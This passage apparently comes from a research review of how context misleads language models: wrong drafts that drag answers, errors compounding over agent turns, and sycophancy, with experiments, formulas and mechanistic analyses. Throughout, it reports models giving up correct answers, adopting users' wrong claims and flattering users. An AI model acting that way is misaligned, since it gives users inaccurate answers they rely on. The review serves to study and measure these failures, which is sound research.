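The researchers had GPT-OSS-20B solve a problem, then put its answer back into the context and asked for a new solution. They repeated this several times, and accuracy fell from round to round. When they instead had the model produce independent answers and took the most common one, accuracy rose with the number of answers.

### How close an answer stays to a wrong draft

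A lower score doesn't show how the draft makes answers worse, since the extra text might simply distract the model. Cheng and colleagues used the Game of 24 to test whether new answers resembled the drafts. The player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic operations, using each number once, to make 24. Any attempt can be drawn as a tree, with the numbers at the tips and the operations at the branching points.

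Take the numbers 2, 4, 6 and 8, and suppose a draft proposes

(8 × 6) ÷ (4 + 2),

which is 8. The tree edit distance between two attempts is the smallest number of changes that turns one tree into the other, where a change inserts, deletes or relabels one point. If the model answers (8 × 6) − (4 + 2), it has relabelled the division as a subtraction. The distance is 1, and the result, 42, is still wrong. The answer (8 × 6) ÷ (4 − 2) is also at distance 1, but it makes 24. A fresh approach such as (8 + 4) + (2 × 6) makes 24 as well and is six changes away from the draft.

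Distance measures only how much of the draft's structure the model has kept, so an answer can be close to the draft and still be right, as the example shows. Answers from models that had seen the draft were clearly closer to it than answers to the same puzzle from models that hadn't, even when the prompt no longer said that the model could reuse sound ideas. The models were therefore following the draft's approach, often without copying its text, and were not just distracted by it.

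*Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) found the same attraction in computer code by measuring the similarity between successive programs written by small code models. A model tended to edit its failed program when it could see it, and was more likely to write something different when it couldn't. The attraction was about as strong in the larger models, up to 7 billion parameters, but it did them less harm because their failed programs were better starting points.

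### Why marking a draft as wrong is not enough

A model that can't find the flaw in a wrong draft may reasonably give the draft some weight, because the drafts came from capable models and correct ones generally raised accuracy a great deal. Cheng and colleagues therefore ran the test again with a prompt in which they told the model several times that the draft's answer was incorrect and warned against copying it.

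This helped most models, but seldom enough to match their scores with no draft. On AIME24, Nemotron-32B rose from 67.5 to 76.9 per cent, compared with 83.8 with no draft, and Qwen3-32B rose from 41.3 to 48.8, compared with 65.0. GPT-OSS-20B stayed at 17.5 per cent, and GPT-OSS-120B fell further, from 43.8 to 25.0. In the Game of 24, answers were still closer to the draft than answers written without it.

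The clearest exception was MMLU-Redux, a collection of multiple-choice questions on many subjects. Several models did better with a draft marked as wrong than with no draft. Nemotron-32B, for example, rose from 67 to 80 per cent. The label probably helps by ruling out one of the options for a model that would otherwise have to guess. Ruling out one number hardly helps with a contest problem that has a numerical answer.

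The researchers also looked separately at cases in which the model itself recognised that the draft was wrong. In these cases, Nemotron-7B scored 76.0 per cent on AIME24, compared with 67.5 per cent when it had no draft, while GPT-OSS-20B scored only 28.5 per cent, compared with 51.9 per cent. The scores for these cases are probably inflated, since a model that finds the error in a draft is more likely to be able to solve that problem. Even so, GPT-OSS-20B often failed to solve the problem after rejecting the draft.

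Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, offers a partial explanation from a simpler setting. An agent writes a command to a software tool, the command fails, and the program adds both the command and the error message to the context. Gumaan measured how much this changes the log-probability of writing exactly the same command again, and split the change into two parts:

total change = effect of the command's text + effect of the error message.

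Gumaan found the first part by replacing the error message with an acknowledgement that didn't indicate success or failure. The second part is the further change when the real error message replaces the acknowledgement.

Six small models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, were more likely to repeat a failed command when the failure was recorded in their context. When the models had four commands to choose from, the probability of the failed command rose from 0.06 to 0.54. The command's own text accounted for 83 per cent of the effect. The error message had little effect. It made the models slightly less likely to repeat the failed code in the program-repair test. In the tool test it made a repeat slightly more likely, perhaps because the message had to name the tool and its inputs again.

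A label such as "incorrect" acts like the error message. It gives the model a reason not to repeat the draft but leaves the draft in the context, where the model's copying mechanisms can still use it. Gumaan's models are very small by current standards, and the text had a weaker effect on the larger ones. The experiment also tested exact repetition, whereas contextual drag can carry over the structure of a solution in new words. It would be worth repeating the measurement with the models Cheng and colleagues used.

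### When reasoning helps

Cheng and colleagues' results seem to contradict the finding that reasoning models don't suffer from self-conditioning. Both studies tested Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on, so the choice of models can't explain the contradiction, but the tasks were very different. In the running-total task, the earlier errors were bare numbers in past turns, and the models didn't go back to them. In the drag experiments, the prompt contained a full draft solution to the same problem the model had to solve. The instruction to check the draft made it hard to ignore, but this was not the main cause of the drag in Qwen3-32B, which scored only 2.5 points higher on AIME24 without the instruction.

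The difficulty of the problem probably matters as well. A reasoning model can add two numbers reliably, so it doesn't need the earlier answers. Cheng and colleagues deliberately chose problems that good models sometimes fail, where a wrong solution gives the model a method to follow that it might not easily replace. Reasoning seems to protect a model when it can work from reliable material and ignore the errors. A more direct test would give reasoning models either a running-total history that includes fully worked mistakes or a contest problem with only a wrong final answer.

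Errors can also arise in a model's own reasoning. *TuringSpace* (2026) gave models interactive CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to tell people from programs. The researchers read the reasoning in 293 failed attempts by three recent models, Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and Qwen3.8-27B. A wrong belief usually formed in the first steps. The models questioned it at least once in 89.4 per cent of the attempts, but gave it up in only 7.5 per cent. In 58 attempts the reasoning reached the right solution or most of it, and in 36 of these the model still kept the wrong belief. The results do not measure how often models correct themselves overall, because the sample leaves out attempts in which a model dropped a wrong belief and went on to succeed.

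An answer can also be right at first and become wrong when new information arrives. A model told that Tweety is a bird may conclude that Tweety flies, but it should withdraw that conclusion when it learns that Tweety is a penguin. *DERELAB* (2026) measured how often models keep their first answer when new information of this kind changes the correct one. Qwen3-32B did so in 48 per cent of conversations, GPT-5.1 in 43 per cent and GPT-5-mini in 2 per cent. GPT-5.1's rate was 5 per cent on related problems about properties that one category inherits from another. A low rate isn't always a good sign, because a model could achieve it by changing its answer whenever the user adds anything.

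### Pigeonholing

Wrong answers in a conversation often go unnoticed. *Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) studied such cases in ten models. In one version, the user asks a question and adds a wrong answer, introduced by "I think the correct answer is". In the other, the assistant appears to have already given the wrong answer, up to ten times, and the user asks the question again without comment. The researchers use "pigeonholing" to mean both repeating mistakes and giving answers that are merely less varied.

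The table gives averages for GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the coding test, the assistant's mistakes filled five earlier turns.

| Effect | Suggestion from the user | Earlier answers from the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in accuracy, spatial reasoning | 39% | 37% |
| Fall in accuracy, coding | 45% | 36% |
| Reversed answers on controversial claims | 18% | 28% |

Neither source was consistently more harmful. The test sets were small, at 43 spatial problems and 50 coding problems, and the model being tested had failed all the coding problems on its first attempt. The drops might be smaller on problems that a model normally solves.

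Nam and colleagues tested three small open models on six sets of multiple-choice questions and found that accuracy fell further as earlier mistakes accumulated. Averaged over the six sets, one earlier mistake lowered accuracy by 10 to 42 per cent, depending on the model, and five lowered it by 24 to 62 per cent. They also checked whether the new mistakes repeated the planted ones. Each question in GPQA-Diamond has three wrong options, so a wrong answer chosen at random would match the planted one about a third of the time. When Gemma 2 2B answered wrongly, its answer matched in 45 per cent of cases after two turns of mistakes attributed to it, 94 per cent after five and 98 per cent after ten. After a user's error, it matched in 35 per cent of cases, which is about chance. Qwen2.5-3B instead matched more often after a user's error (89 per cent) than after ten turns of mistakes attributed to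 it (75 per cent).

The planted answers were wrong options chosen at random, not mistakes the models were inclined to make. Across 50 questions, accuracy without the planted answer was only weakly related to accuracy with it, and the relation generally weakened as the turns accumulated. A bad context can therefore lead a model to the wrong answer even on a question it otherwise answers reliably.

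### Narrower answers and reversed views

A context can narrow a model's answers even when everything in it is correct. To measure this on multiple-choice questions, Nam and colleagues asked each question 50 times and calculated the entropy of the answers,

H = −Σ p log₂ p,

where p is the share of answers that went to each option. With four options, H is 2 if the model spreads its choices evenly and 0 if it always makes the same choice. In Gemma 2 9B, the average fell from 0.86 to 0.20 after five turns with the same wrong answer and to 0 after ten. Entropy also fell when the planted answers were right. That does no harm in a quiz, but it does show that the models' growing certainty had little to do with whether the answer was correct.

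When a task has many good answers, losing variety is a problem in itself. The researchers took five programming problems and wrote a correct but unusual solution to each. For a puzzle about rearranging three letters, for instance, the program looked up the answer in a list of all six arrangements. Claude Sonnet 4.6 normally wrote 13, 3 and 27 different programs in 50 attempts at each of the first three problems. After five turns with the sample solution, it wrote the same program in all 50 attempts at each problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro was much less affected and wrote between 38 and 45 different programs per problem.

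Gemini did narrow its answers to open-ended questions. On PRISM, a collection of real users' prompts, it gave an average of 49 different replies in 50 attempts, but only 8 after one of its replies had appeared five times in the context. GPT-4.1 only went from 48 to 46. These counts treat two replies as different if a single character differs, so they overstate the initial variety. It is also unusual for a context to contain five identical replies to the same question, and this may reasonably indicate that the reply should stay the same. Part of the effect may be the self-reinforcement that produces verbatim loops.

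To test reversed views, Nam and colleagues used 56 controversial claims, such as that employers should be allowed to monitor employees with tracking mechanisms. Each model answered yes or no 50 times to establish its usual view. With nothing in the context, it departed from that view less than 5 per cent of the time. When the user supported the opposite view, 18 per cent of answers reversed. When the opposite view appeared as the assistant's own earlier answer, which it had never actually given, 28 per cent reversed. A tendency to agree with the user can't explain that difference.

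### Context poisoning

Agents are especially vulnerable to their own mistakes because they work for a long time and write many of the notes they later rely on. Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes an agent that used a Gemini model to play Pokémon on a simulated Game Boy. The program stored the agent's actions in its context, replaced them with a summary every 100 turns, and compressed the summaries every 1,000 turns. The context also held three main goals and several lesser ones.

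Google calls it context poisoning when false information about the game gets into the agent's goals and summaries. The agent can then pursue an impossible goal for a long time. For example, if it wrongly notes that it needs a certain item to pass a guard, it will act on that note, and its next summary will describe a search for the item. After a few rounds, the context may no longer show where the idea came from. A second instance of Gemini reviewed the agent's play every 25 turns and tried to point out hallucinations, but it saw the same context, so it could have trouble recognising a false note that the rest of the context seemed to confirm.

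*CompAct-Bench* (2026) follows one such error through the summaries of twelve models. An agent trying to identify a school from a list of clues assumed that the school was in a gold-rush town, although the question didn't say so. It had also found Emmanuel College, which fitted two of the clues and contradicted two others. Each of the twelve models then summarized the agent's context, and the agent continued from that summary.

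All twelve summaries kept the gold-rush town. With the full context, the agent did not accept Emmanuel College and searched for 31 more actions. With ten of the summaries, it mostly stopped early with a wrong answer, after 2 to 22 actions. Five summaries recorded one of the contradictions, and the agent moved on from Emmanuel College, but in four cases it settled on another school that didn't fit either. In one run, it explicitly rejected that other school in its second action and came back to it twenty actions later. Only two summaries kept other possibilities open and led to the right answer, one of them because the agent found a web page that reproduced the question.

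The frequency of such failures is harder to estimate. Sinha and colleagues read annotated records of failed agent runs and looked for agents that repeated or built on their earlier mistakes. They found this behaviour in about 20 per cent of the failures on GAIA, a set of research questions, 33 per cent on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and 48 per cent on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text form. These are estimates from reading the records, and which step was the mistake is often debatable. Unlike in the running-total task, nobody replaced the errors with correct steps to see whether the agent would then have succeeded.

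## How a user's stated opinion changes a model's answer

A user's wrong answer can lead a model into error, much as a wrong draft can. Researchers call this sycophancy, a term that covers unwarranted validation of the user as well as unwarranted agreement. Factual sycophancy is narrower and means that a model gets a question wrong that it would otherwise get right, because the user asserted a wrong answer. For example, a model might answer "1889" when simply asked what year the Eiffel Tower was completed, but "1899" when the user's message includes that wrong date. If the model answers "1899" in both cases, its error is not factual sycophancy.

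*The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) traces a popular definition of sycophancy to Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, who describe it as a tendency to match the user's beliefs rather than answer truthfully. That definition works for the date of the Eiffel Tower, but not for the view that Paris should have torn it down, because there is no true answer. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) therefore defines opinion sycophancy as a shift from a neutral position to endorsing the user's opinion as the model's own.

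### Agreement and praise

A reply could also praise without agreeing, by keeping the correct date but calling the coat-hanger joke brilliant. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) distinguishes agreement, which is whether a model adopts the user's position, from praise, which is how highly it rates that position, the user's work or the user. Most of the excessive praise in that research exaggerated the quality of something the user had contributed.

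*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) reports that sycophantic agreement and sycophantic praise are separate inside models. For each behaviour, the researchers found a direction, a pattern of numbers that they could add to the residual stream to increase the behaviour or subtract to reduce it. They could change either behaviour without affecting the other. Agreement with a user who is right also had its own direction.

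Far more research deals with agreement than with praise. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, reviewed 70 papers and sorted them by what the model responds to and how openly it does so. The table shows how many papers covered each kind, and a paper that covered several kinds is counted under each.

| | Checkable claims | Opinions and values | The user's abilities or character | The user's feelings |
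|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openly | 44 | 30 | 12 | 11 |
| By implication | 11 | 16 | 1 | 5 |

Different tests of sycophancy can rank the same model in opposite ways. Google's Gemini was the most sycophantic model in SycEval, which measures whether models yield to factual objections, but the least sycophantic in ELEPHANT, which looks at validation and framing in personal advice. Ye and colleagues surveyed 106 experts, and 94 per cent agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems, but the experts disagreed about what counts as sycophantic. Most included flattery, for example, but not softened criticism that serves the same purpose.

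A user's stated opinion can also affect a response in subtler ways that don't change the model's answer. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) lists several, including leaving out an awkward caveat and matching the user's certainty. An experiment that measures only changed answers will miss these effects.

The word "sycophancy" also suggests a motive, since a sycophant is ordinarily someone who flatters people to gain something from them. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) objects that none of the measures it reviewed tests how people perceive the behaviour, and recommends the term "agreeableness bias" for research that doesn't test this. Ye and colleagues use "sycophancy" for a pattern in a model's outputs and assume nothing about intent. Experiments can still test whether approval plays a part, but they need a good measure of how much a user's claim changes a model's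 answer.

### Gap, push and flip

The usual measure is the share of answers that change. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, show why this is not enough. They tested 13 versions of open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on four sets of multiple-choice questions. Each model saw every question alone and then with a sentence such as "I think the answer is B" in front of it. Instead of waiting for a written answer, the researchers read the probability of each answer letter and calculated two quantities:

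gap = log P(own answer) − log P(suggested answer)

push = gap on the plain question − gap after the suggestion

The model's own answer is the one it gives the highest probability when the question doesn't include the user's opinion. Suppose that is C, with a probability of 0.70, while B has 0.10. The gap is log(0.70/0.10), or 1.95. After the user suggests B, the probability of C falls to 0.40 and that of B rises to 0.50, so the gap becomes log(0.40/0.50), or −0.22. The push is the drop in the gap, 1.95 − (−0.22) = 2.17, which means the user's sentence multiplied the odds of B over C by almost nine. B is now the most probable answer, a change that Yao and colleagues call a flip.

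Now take a second model that starts with 0.97 for C and 0.01 for B, a gap of 4.57. The same push of 2.17 leaves a gap of 2.40, so C is still about 11 times as probable as B and the answer stays the same. A flip rate would make the second model look resistant to the user, although the user's claim moved it exactly as far. A flip needs a push at least as large as the gap. (Even then, a third option may come out on top.)

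The real models behaved much like this pair. Within a model, the push from "I think the answer is B" varied by a factor of two or three at most between loosely and firmly held answers, while the gap between the model's first and second choices grew several-fold. Whether an answer flipped therefore depended mainly on the initial size of the gap. Post-training made the gap about two to twenty times as large, usually with little change in accuracy, so the released models flipped less often than their base models even though the push was no weaker. Yao and colleagues cite *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) for a similar finding, that training on instructions mostly widens the gap rather than weakening the push. A large gap also makes wrong answers harder to correct. To compare models fairly, Yao and colleagues sorted the questions into five groups by the size of the gap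 and compared models within each group.

Part of the push comes from the mere mention of an option. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" makes no claim about the answer, but it had between half and all of the push of a professor's statement that the answer is B, and between a third and three-quarters of the push of the strongest sentence, in which the user insists on B. This looks like contextual entrainment. If a user's claim has a push of 3 and the bare mention has a push of 1.5, only the other 1.5 can count as deference to the user. Even a claim from a stranger "who gets these things wrong almost every time" moved every model towards the stranger's answer, though a sensible reader would take it as a reason to choose a different one.

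Of the questions they had answered correctly without the suggestion, the post-trained models followed it on 12 to 52 per cent when it came before the question, and on 61 to 100 per cent when the same sentence came as a reply to their answer. Firmness also protected answers less when the suggestion came as a reply. The post-trained OLMo-2 models then changed all of their firmest answers, though Qwen2.5 changed only about a quarter of its own.

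The user can also object without offering an alternative, for example by saying "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Yao and colleagues could not measure a push toward a particular answer in this case, so they counted how often the model abandoned its correct answer. The released models abandoned more than half of their least firmly held answers and between 6 and 52 per cent of their most firmly held ones. Deferring to a claim in the prompt and giving in to an objection also seem to originate at different stages of training.

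All these measurements come from the first token of an answer to a multiple-choice question. They don't cover models that reason before answering, which might detect the user's mistake while reasoning.

### Following the opinion through the network

The push measures how far a claim moves the answer, but not how. In *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) looked for the mechanism in three post-trained models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, chiefly Llama-3.1-8B. In one of their examples, the model correctly answers a science question with (D), helium, but switches to (B), hydrogen, when the user adds "I believe the answer is (B)".

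The researchers kept only questions that the model answered correctly by itself, and went on answering correctly when they swapped the letters or the texts of the options. Llama gave in to at least one wrong opinion on about a third of these questions, and the team studied those cases with activation patching. This technique copies part of a model's internal state from one run into another:

1. Run the model on the plain question and save the residual stream at the last token, layer by layer.
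2. Run it again on the question with the user's opinion, but at one chosen layer replace the record at the last token with the saved one.
3. Let the remaining layers run as usual and see how far the answer moves back towards helium.
4. Repeat this for every layer.

If Δ is the logit of the original answer minus the logit of the suggested one, the result of a patch is

recovery = (Δ_patched − Δ_opinion) / (Δ_plain − Δ_opinion).

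A value of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it fully restored the original preference. Here Δ is the gap, and the denominator is the push. In the worked case, a patch that raised the gap from −0.22 to 1.08 would have a recovery of 1.30/2.17, or 0.60.

A successful patch could have replaced either the opinion or an answer the model had already chosen. To distinguish the two, Chen and colleagues made a control prompt with no opinion, in which they swapped the letters of the options helium and hydrogen. The model's answer again changed from (D) to (B), but this time (B) was correct. Patching the plain run into the control had almost no effect up to layer 16 and a large effect from layer 17, so the model must begin retrieving its answer at layer 17. When the prompt contained an opinion, recovery started to rise around layer 12. The opinion had therefore reached the last token several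 layers before the model retrieved an answer, and it biased that retrieval.

The team next patched one attention head at a time and found two groups. Retrieval heads, in the later layers, affected both the opinion prompt and the control, and carried whichever answer the model was going to give. Opinion heads, in the earlier layers, had an effect only when the user had stated an opinion. The researchers had selected only cases in which the model's answer was sycophantic. When they replaced the output of four opinion heads with the output from the plain run, the share of sycophantic answers fell from 100 to 13.5 per cent.

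Ablation is a cruder test because it removes everything a head does, including anything unrelated to the opinion. Even so, ablating a single opinion head raised accuracy on the opinion prompts from zero to as much as 44 per cent, while accuracy on the plain questions fell by at most 6 percentage points. Ablating a small set of heads removed most of the sycophancy in Llama. In the Mistral and Gemma models, the sycophancy was spread across more heads.

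None of the ten strongest opinion heads met the usual criteria for an induction head, which could have copied the letter B from the user's message. The researchers also rewrote the opinions so that they shared no content words with the option. Instead of naming hydrogen, for example, the user said the answer was "the lightest and most abundant element, forming the bulk of stars". Eight of the ten strongest heads were the same as before.

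The opinion heads seem to carry a pointer to the option the user prefers, and later layers look up what it points to. Chen and colleagues tested this by moving a head's output from one question into an unrelated one. Output from a retrieval head made the first question's wrong answer considerably more probable in the second, but output from an opinion head had about a fifth of that effect, as one would expect if it points to an option in a list that the second question doesn't contain. Copying still contributes to the shift toward the user's opinion, since merely mentioning B has an effect, but it can't explain how a description leads a model to a word that the user never wrote.

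Asking "Are you sure?" changes the model's answer through a largely different set of attention heads. When the user rejected the model's answer and proposed another, eight of the ten strongest heads were the same as those identified earlier. When the user expressed only doubt, four were. Several of the heads specific to doubt encoded the model's original, correct answer, which suggests that they suppress it, leading the model to choose another option. The result for doubt comes from fewer models, because the researchers excluded Gemma, which changed its answer on only 12 usable questions.

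### Seeking approval or trusting the context

The common explanation for why a user's opinion has so much influence is that preference training, in which people rated agreeable answers highly, taught models to seek approval. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, propose instead that models give too much weight to claims in their context, whoever makes them. On this view, a user who states a wrong date affects the answer in much the same way as a website that gives the same date. Revising an answer in response to a claim is often right, but it becomes factual sycophancy when the model gives a bare assertion more weight than it deserves.

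The two explanations predict different results when someone other than the user makes the claim. Shapira and colleagues tested two OpenAI models (GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra) and two Anthropic models (Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5) on multiple-choice questions that each model could answer correctly. They added a sentence endorsing the wrong option that another model found most plausible, and varied the source of the endorsement. The source was the user, a friend or other unqualified person, a professor, a textbook, several independent experts, or a lookup tool.

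Every kind of source led models to wrong answers, and sources that sounded credible did so far more often than the user. Models followed a source more often when the prompt described it as right 90 per cent of the time rather than 50 or 20 per cent. Tool results were especially persuasive, and for most models they were nearly as persuasive when the user merely reported them.

Most of these claims still reached the model in the user's message. A user who writes "a professor says it's B" may well hope to hear that the professor is right, so following the professor could be another way of pleasing the user. To test this, a further experiment had the user say "I believe the answer is" one wrong option while the professor or other source backed a different one. The researchers also swapped the two options to balance the test. When models changed their answer, they more often chose the option backed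 by the source that the prompt presented as more trustworthy, in many cases by a large margin. If they were changing their answers to please the user, they should have chosen the user's option more often.

Shapira and colleagues then told the model in one condition that the user would see its reply and could respond, and in the other that only an independent grader would see it. Both times, they told the model that the score depended only on factual correctness. The user's wrong claim shifted the answers by about the same amount in both conditions.

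A model could produce that result by ignoring the information about its audience, so the researchers checked for this. They asked the models who would receive the reply and also gave them a game with two choices. For example, RELAY might earn 0.8 points if the user received the reply and nothing otherwise, while SAFE earned 0.4 points either way. A model that keeps track of its audience should choose RELAY only when the user will receive the reply.

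The audience experiment is good evidence that models don't work out in each case whom they need to please. It is weaker evidence about how they came to agree so readily. If training repeatedly rewarded agreement, it could have produced a habit that persists when there is nobody to please, and a sentence about a private grader would not stop it. Models could then agree because agreement won approval in training, without aiming for approval now.

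### Removing the weights behind sycophancy

If user claims and other claims work through the same parts of the network, damaging one process should damage the other. Shapira and colleagues tested this in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B by pruning, which means setting chosen parameters, or weights, to zero. They collected 512 cases per model in which it had given in to a user's wrong suggestion or doubt. For each weight w they estimated how much harder the sycophantic answer would become to produce without it:

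pruning score = average of −w × ∂ℓ/∂w,

where ℓ is the penalty (−log P) on the sycophantic answer and ∂ℓ/∂w is the rate at which that penalty changes with the weight. A high score marks a weight that supports sycophancy. A second set of ordinary questions and instructions identified weights that the model needed for other things, and the researchers protected the most important of these. They then set the 1,000 highest-scoring weights to zero, about one in ten million.

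On new questions with the same kinds of user influence, pruning reduced the rate of flipped answers from 57 to 38 per cent in Llama and from 51 to 29 per cent in Qwen. Removing 1,000 random weights of similar size and location changed almost nothing. The pruned models did about as well as before on most tests of reading, knowledge and programming, and they could still learn the meaning of made-up labels from examples in the prompt.

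None of the examples used to choose the weights contained a claim from an outside source. The table shows how much different claims raised the log-odds of the answer they supported, before and after pruning. This measure is like the push, but it compares the supported answer with all the other options combined.

| Claim in the prompt | Llama, before | Llama, after | Qwen, before | Qwen, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
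| User supports a wrong answer | 5.59 | 3.63 | 16.37 | 9.42 |
| Reliable source supports a wrong answer | 6.49 | 3.88 | 24.97 | 15.91 |
| User supports the right answer | 5.91 | 2.95 | 19.06 | 13.29 |
| Reliable source supports the right answer | 6.14 | 2.86 | 24.86 | 18.72 |

Pruning reduced the influence of claims for a wrong answer by between 35 and 42 per cent, and the reduction was about the same for claims from users and from outside sources. It also reduced the influence of claims for the right answer, so the pruned models were harder to correct.

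The researchers then selected weights again, using only claims from outside sources. Of the 1,000 weights they found, 39 per cent in Llama and 30 per cent in Qwen were also among those selected for sycophancy. Repeating the sycophancy selection with different examples gave an overlap of 85 per cent in Llama and 70 per cent in Qwen, while selecting weights for plain factual recall gave about 1 per cent. The overlap for outside sources is therefore far larger than chance or general knowledge would explain, but it is well short of complete, so some weights may deal specifically with the user.

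### The user's extra pull

The second explanation doesn't obviously account for all of the user's influence. The frontier models followed an unsupported claim more often when it was the user's own than when it came from a neutral third party, such as a friend the user had asked. Neither the user nor the third party has any stated expertise, so a model that weighed only the evidence should treat their claims much alike. A second-hand report could be slightly weaker evidence than a first-hand one, but approval is at least as natural an explanation for the difference.

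Two other results support the same conclusion. In the smaller models that Yao and colleagues tested, a user who insisted on an answer generally swayed the models more than a professor who stated or insisted on one. The professor swayed these models more by simply stating the answer than by insisting on it. If models took insistence as a sign of confidence, and confidence as evidence, insisting should have made both the user and the professor more persuasive.

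The pruning study also included users who merely wanted an answer to be true, with lines such as "I really want the answer to be" followed by a wrong option. Before pruning, these wishes changed 58 per cent of Llama's answers and 74 per cent of Qwen's, at least as many as the ordinary suggestions and doubts did. Since a wish is not evidence about a fact, this is hard to describe as trusting a claim too much. However, some of the lines are close to instructions ("I'd be pleased if you said" B), so the models might have been following an instruction, and mentioning the option would have had some effect by itself. Shapira and colleagues tested these wishes only on the two small open models, and it would be useful to try them on the frontier models, with both kinds of audience.

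The experiments support the view that models give too much weight to claims in general, not just the user's, at least on factual questions in the models tested. Approval-seeking seems to increase the effect when the claim comes from the user, but nobody has measured its contribution separately from those of obedience and of simply mentioning the claim.

### Several kinds of sycophancy

Even a full explanation of factual sycophancy might not apply to the other kinds. In July 2026 Baez and colleagues compared factual and opinion sycophancy inside two models. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal state as input, to recognise sycophantic replies of one kind and then tested it on the other. The probe's score is the chance that it ranks a random sycophantic reply above a random non-sycophantic one, so guessing would score 0.5.

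In Gemma-3-12B, a probe trained on factual cases scored 0.91 on opinion cases, almost as high as the 0.93 of a probe trained on opinions. In Llama-3.1-8B, the corresponding figures were 0.61 and 0.92. Steering with a direction taken from one kind of sycophancy strongly controlled the other kind in Gemma, but had a much weaker effect in Llama. Whether sycophancy about facts and sycophancy about opinions share a mechanism may therefore depend on the model.

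In *Gotta Catch them all* (July 2026), Jain, Yost and Abdullah divide sycophancy into three modes by its apparent reason, which may be warmth, winning approval or avoiding conflict. They gave Gemma-2-9B 948 situations involving social pressure, each with a system prompt for one of the modes or a neutral one. The replies looked so similar that another model, reading only the text, identified the condition in just 58 per cent of cases. But a probe on Gemma's internal states separated the modes perfectly from layer 14 onwards.

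Different system prompts leave different traces in a model regardless of how it then behaves, so perfect separation of the modes is weaker evidence than it seems. When the researchers removed the prompts and used only the situations to create pressure, a probe still separated the modes with 96.7 per cent accuracy. This result is more informative, although they acknowledge that the probe may have picked up regularities in how the situations were worded. The model also used mostly the same attention heads for all the modes. Of the 96 heads the researchers examined, 26 mattered more for warmth than for the other modes, and none was specific to approval or conflict avoidance.

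With the neutral prompt, the model's internal state was closest to conflict avoidance in 85 per cent of comparisons, but its text most often resembled approval-seeking. Jain and colleagues say this challenges the view that post-trained models mainly seek approval. The evidence is suggestive at best, because it comes from one model and depends on how well three written personas represent the motives they are named after. Removing the directions that distinguished the modes also changed the model's behaviour very little.

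Pruning provides a more practical test of whether giving up correct answers is linked to flattering or validating the user. Shapira and colleagues removed weights that made Llama and Qwen give up correct answers, then gave the models tasks that invite praise and validation. Averaged over mathematics, arguments and poems, Llama's feedback was overly positive in 49 per cent of cases before pruning and 50 per cent after, while Qwen's rose from 42 to 48 per cent. On ELEPHANT's open-ended questions, the average score for validation, indirectness and acceptance of the user's framing fell by less than two points in both models and stayed above 90 per cent. These results give no consistent evidence that the pruned weights also made the models flatter or validate the user.

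## Where agreement with the user comes from

Researchers have disagreed about the origin of sycophancy since they first measured it. In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues gave models questions from users who first introduced themselves and stated a view on politics, philosophy or language-processing research. Large base models already tended to choose the answer that fitted the user's view, and training on human preferences did not change the strength of this tendency. As Yao and colleagues recount, Jerry Wei and colleagues found the same tendency in 2023 in large base versions of Google's PaLM, and training on instructions made it stronger. But when the blogger nostalgebraist ran one of Perez's tests on OpenAI's base models, they showed little or no sycophancy. Only OpenAI's later instruction-trained models clearly agreed with the user.

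### What human ratings reward

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues make the best-known case that human ratings cause models to agree with users. They tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user said "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 per cent of questions. A wrong suggestion from a user who was "really not sure" lowered accuracy by up to 27 per cent. The assistants also repeated users' errors about who wrote a poem. When a user shared John Donne's "Song" and attributed it to Sylvia Plath, one assistant discussed it as Plath's, although it could name Donne when asked.

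Developers had trained all five assistants on human feedback, so the team examined 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public collection of human choices. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs. The researchers then fitted a formula for the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Σ α_i φ_i)).

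Here φ_i is +1 if answer A has more of feature i, −1 if answer B has more and 0 if they are equal, and α_i is the weight people give to the feature. If two answers differ only in a feature weighted 0.24, the probability that people prefer the one with more of it is about 56 per cent instead of 50. No feature had a much larger effect than that. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently one of the features that best predicted people's choices, but people also favoured truthful answers.

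Sharma and colleagues next looked at the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. They collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote several replies to a user who believed each one. The reward model scored a persuasive sycophantic reply above a brief correction 95 per cent of the time. That figure probably overstates how strongly it rewards agreement, because the brief corrections gave no explanation, while each sycophantic reply was the one that another reward model had scored highest out of 4,096 attempts. When the correction explained why the user was wrong, the reward model usually scored it higher, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the sycophantic reply higher 45 per cent of the time. People who compared the same kinds of reply without internet access also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder.

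Using this reward model had mixed effects. As Claude 2 went through reinforcement learning, its feedback became more biased towards work the user liked, and it repeated more of the user's mistakes. In a separate test, the researchers had an earlier model write up to 32 answers and let the reward model pick the best. The chosen answers were less likely to follow a user's wrong belief or repeat a mistake, though a version of the reward model prompted to value truth did better. Claude 2 was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so Sharma and colleagues concluded that earlier training probably contributes too.

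### Thirteen checkpoints from five lineages

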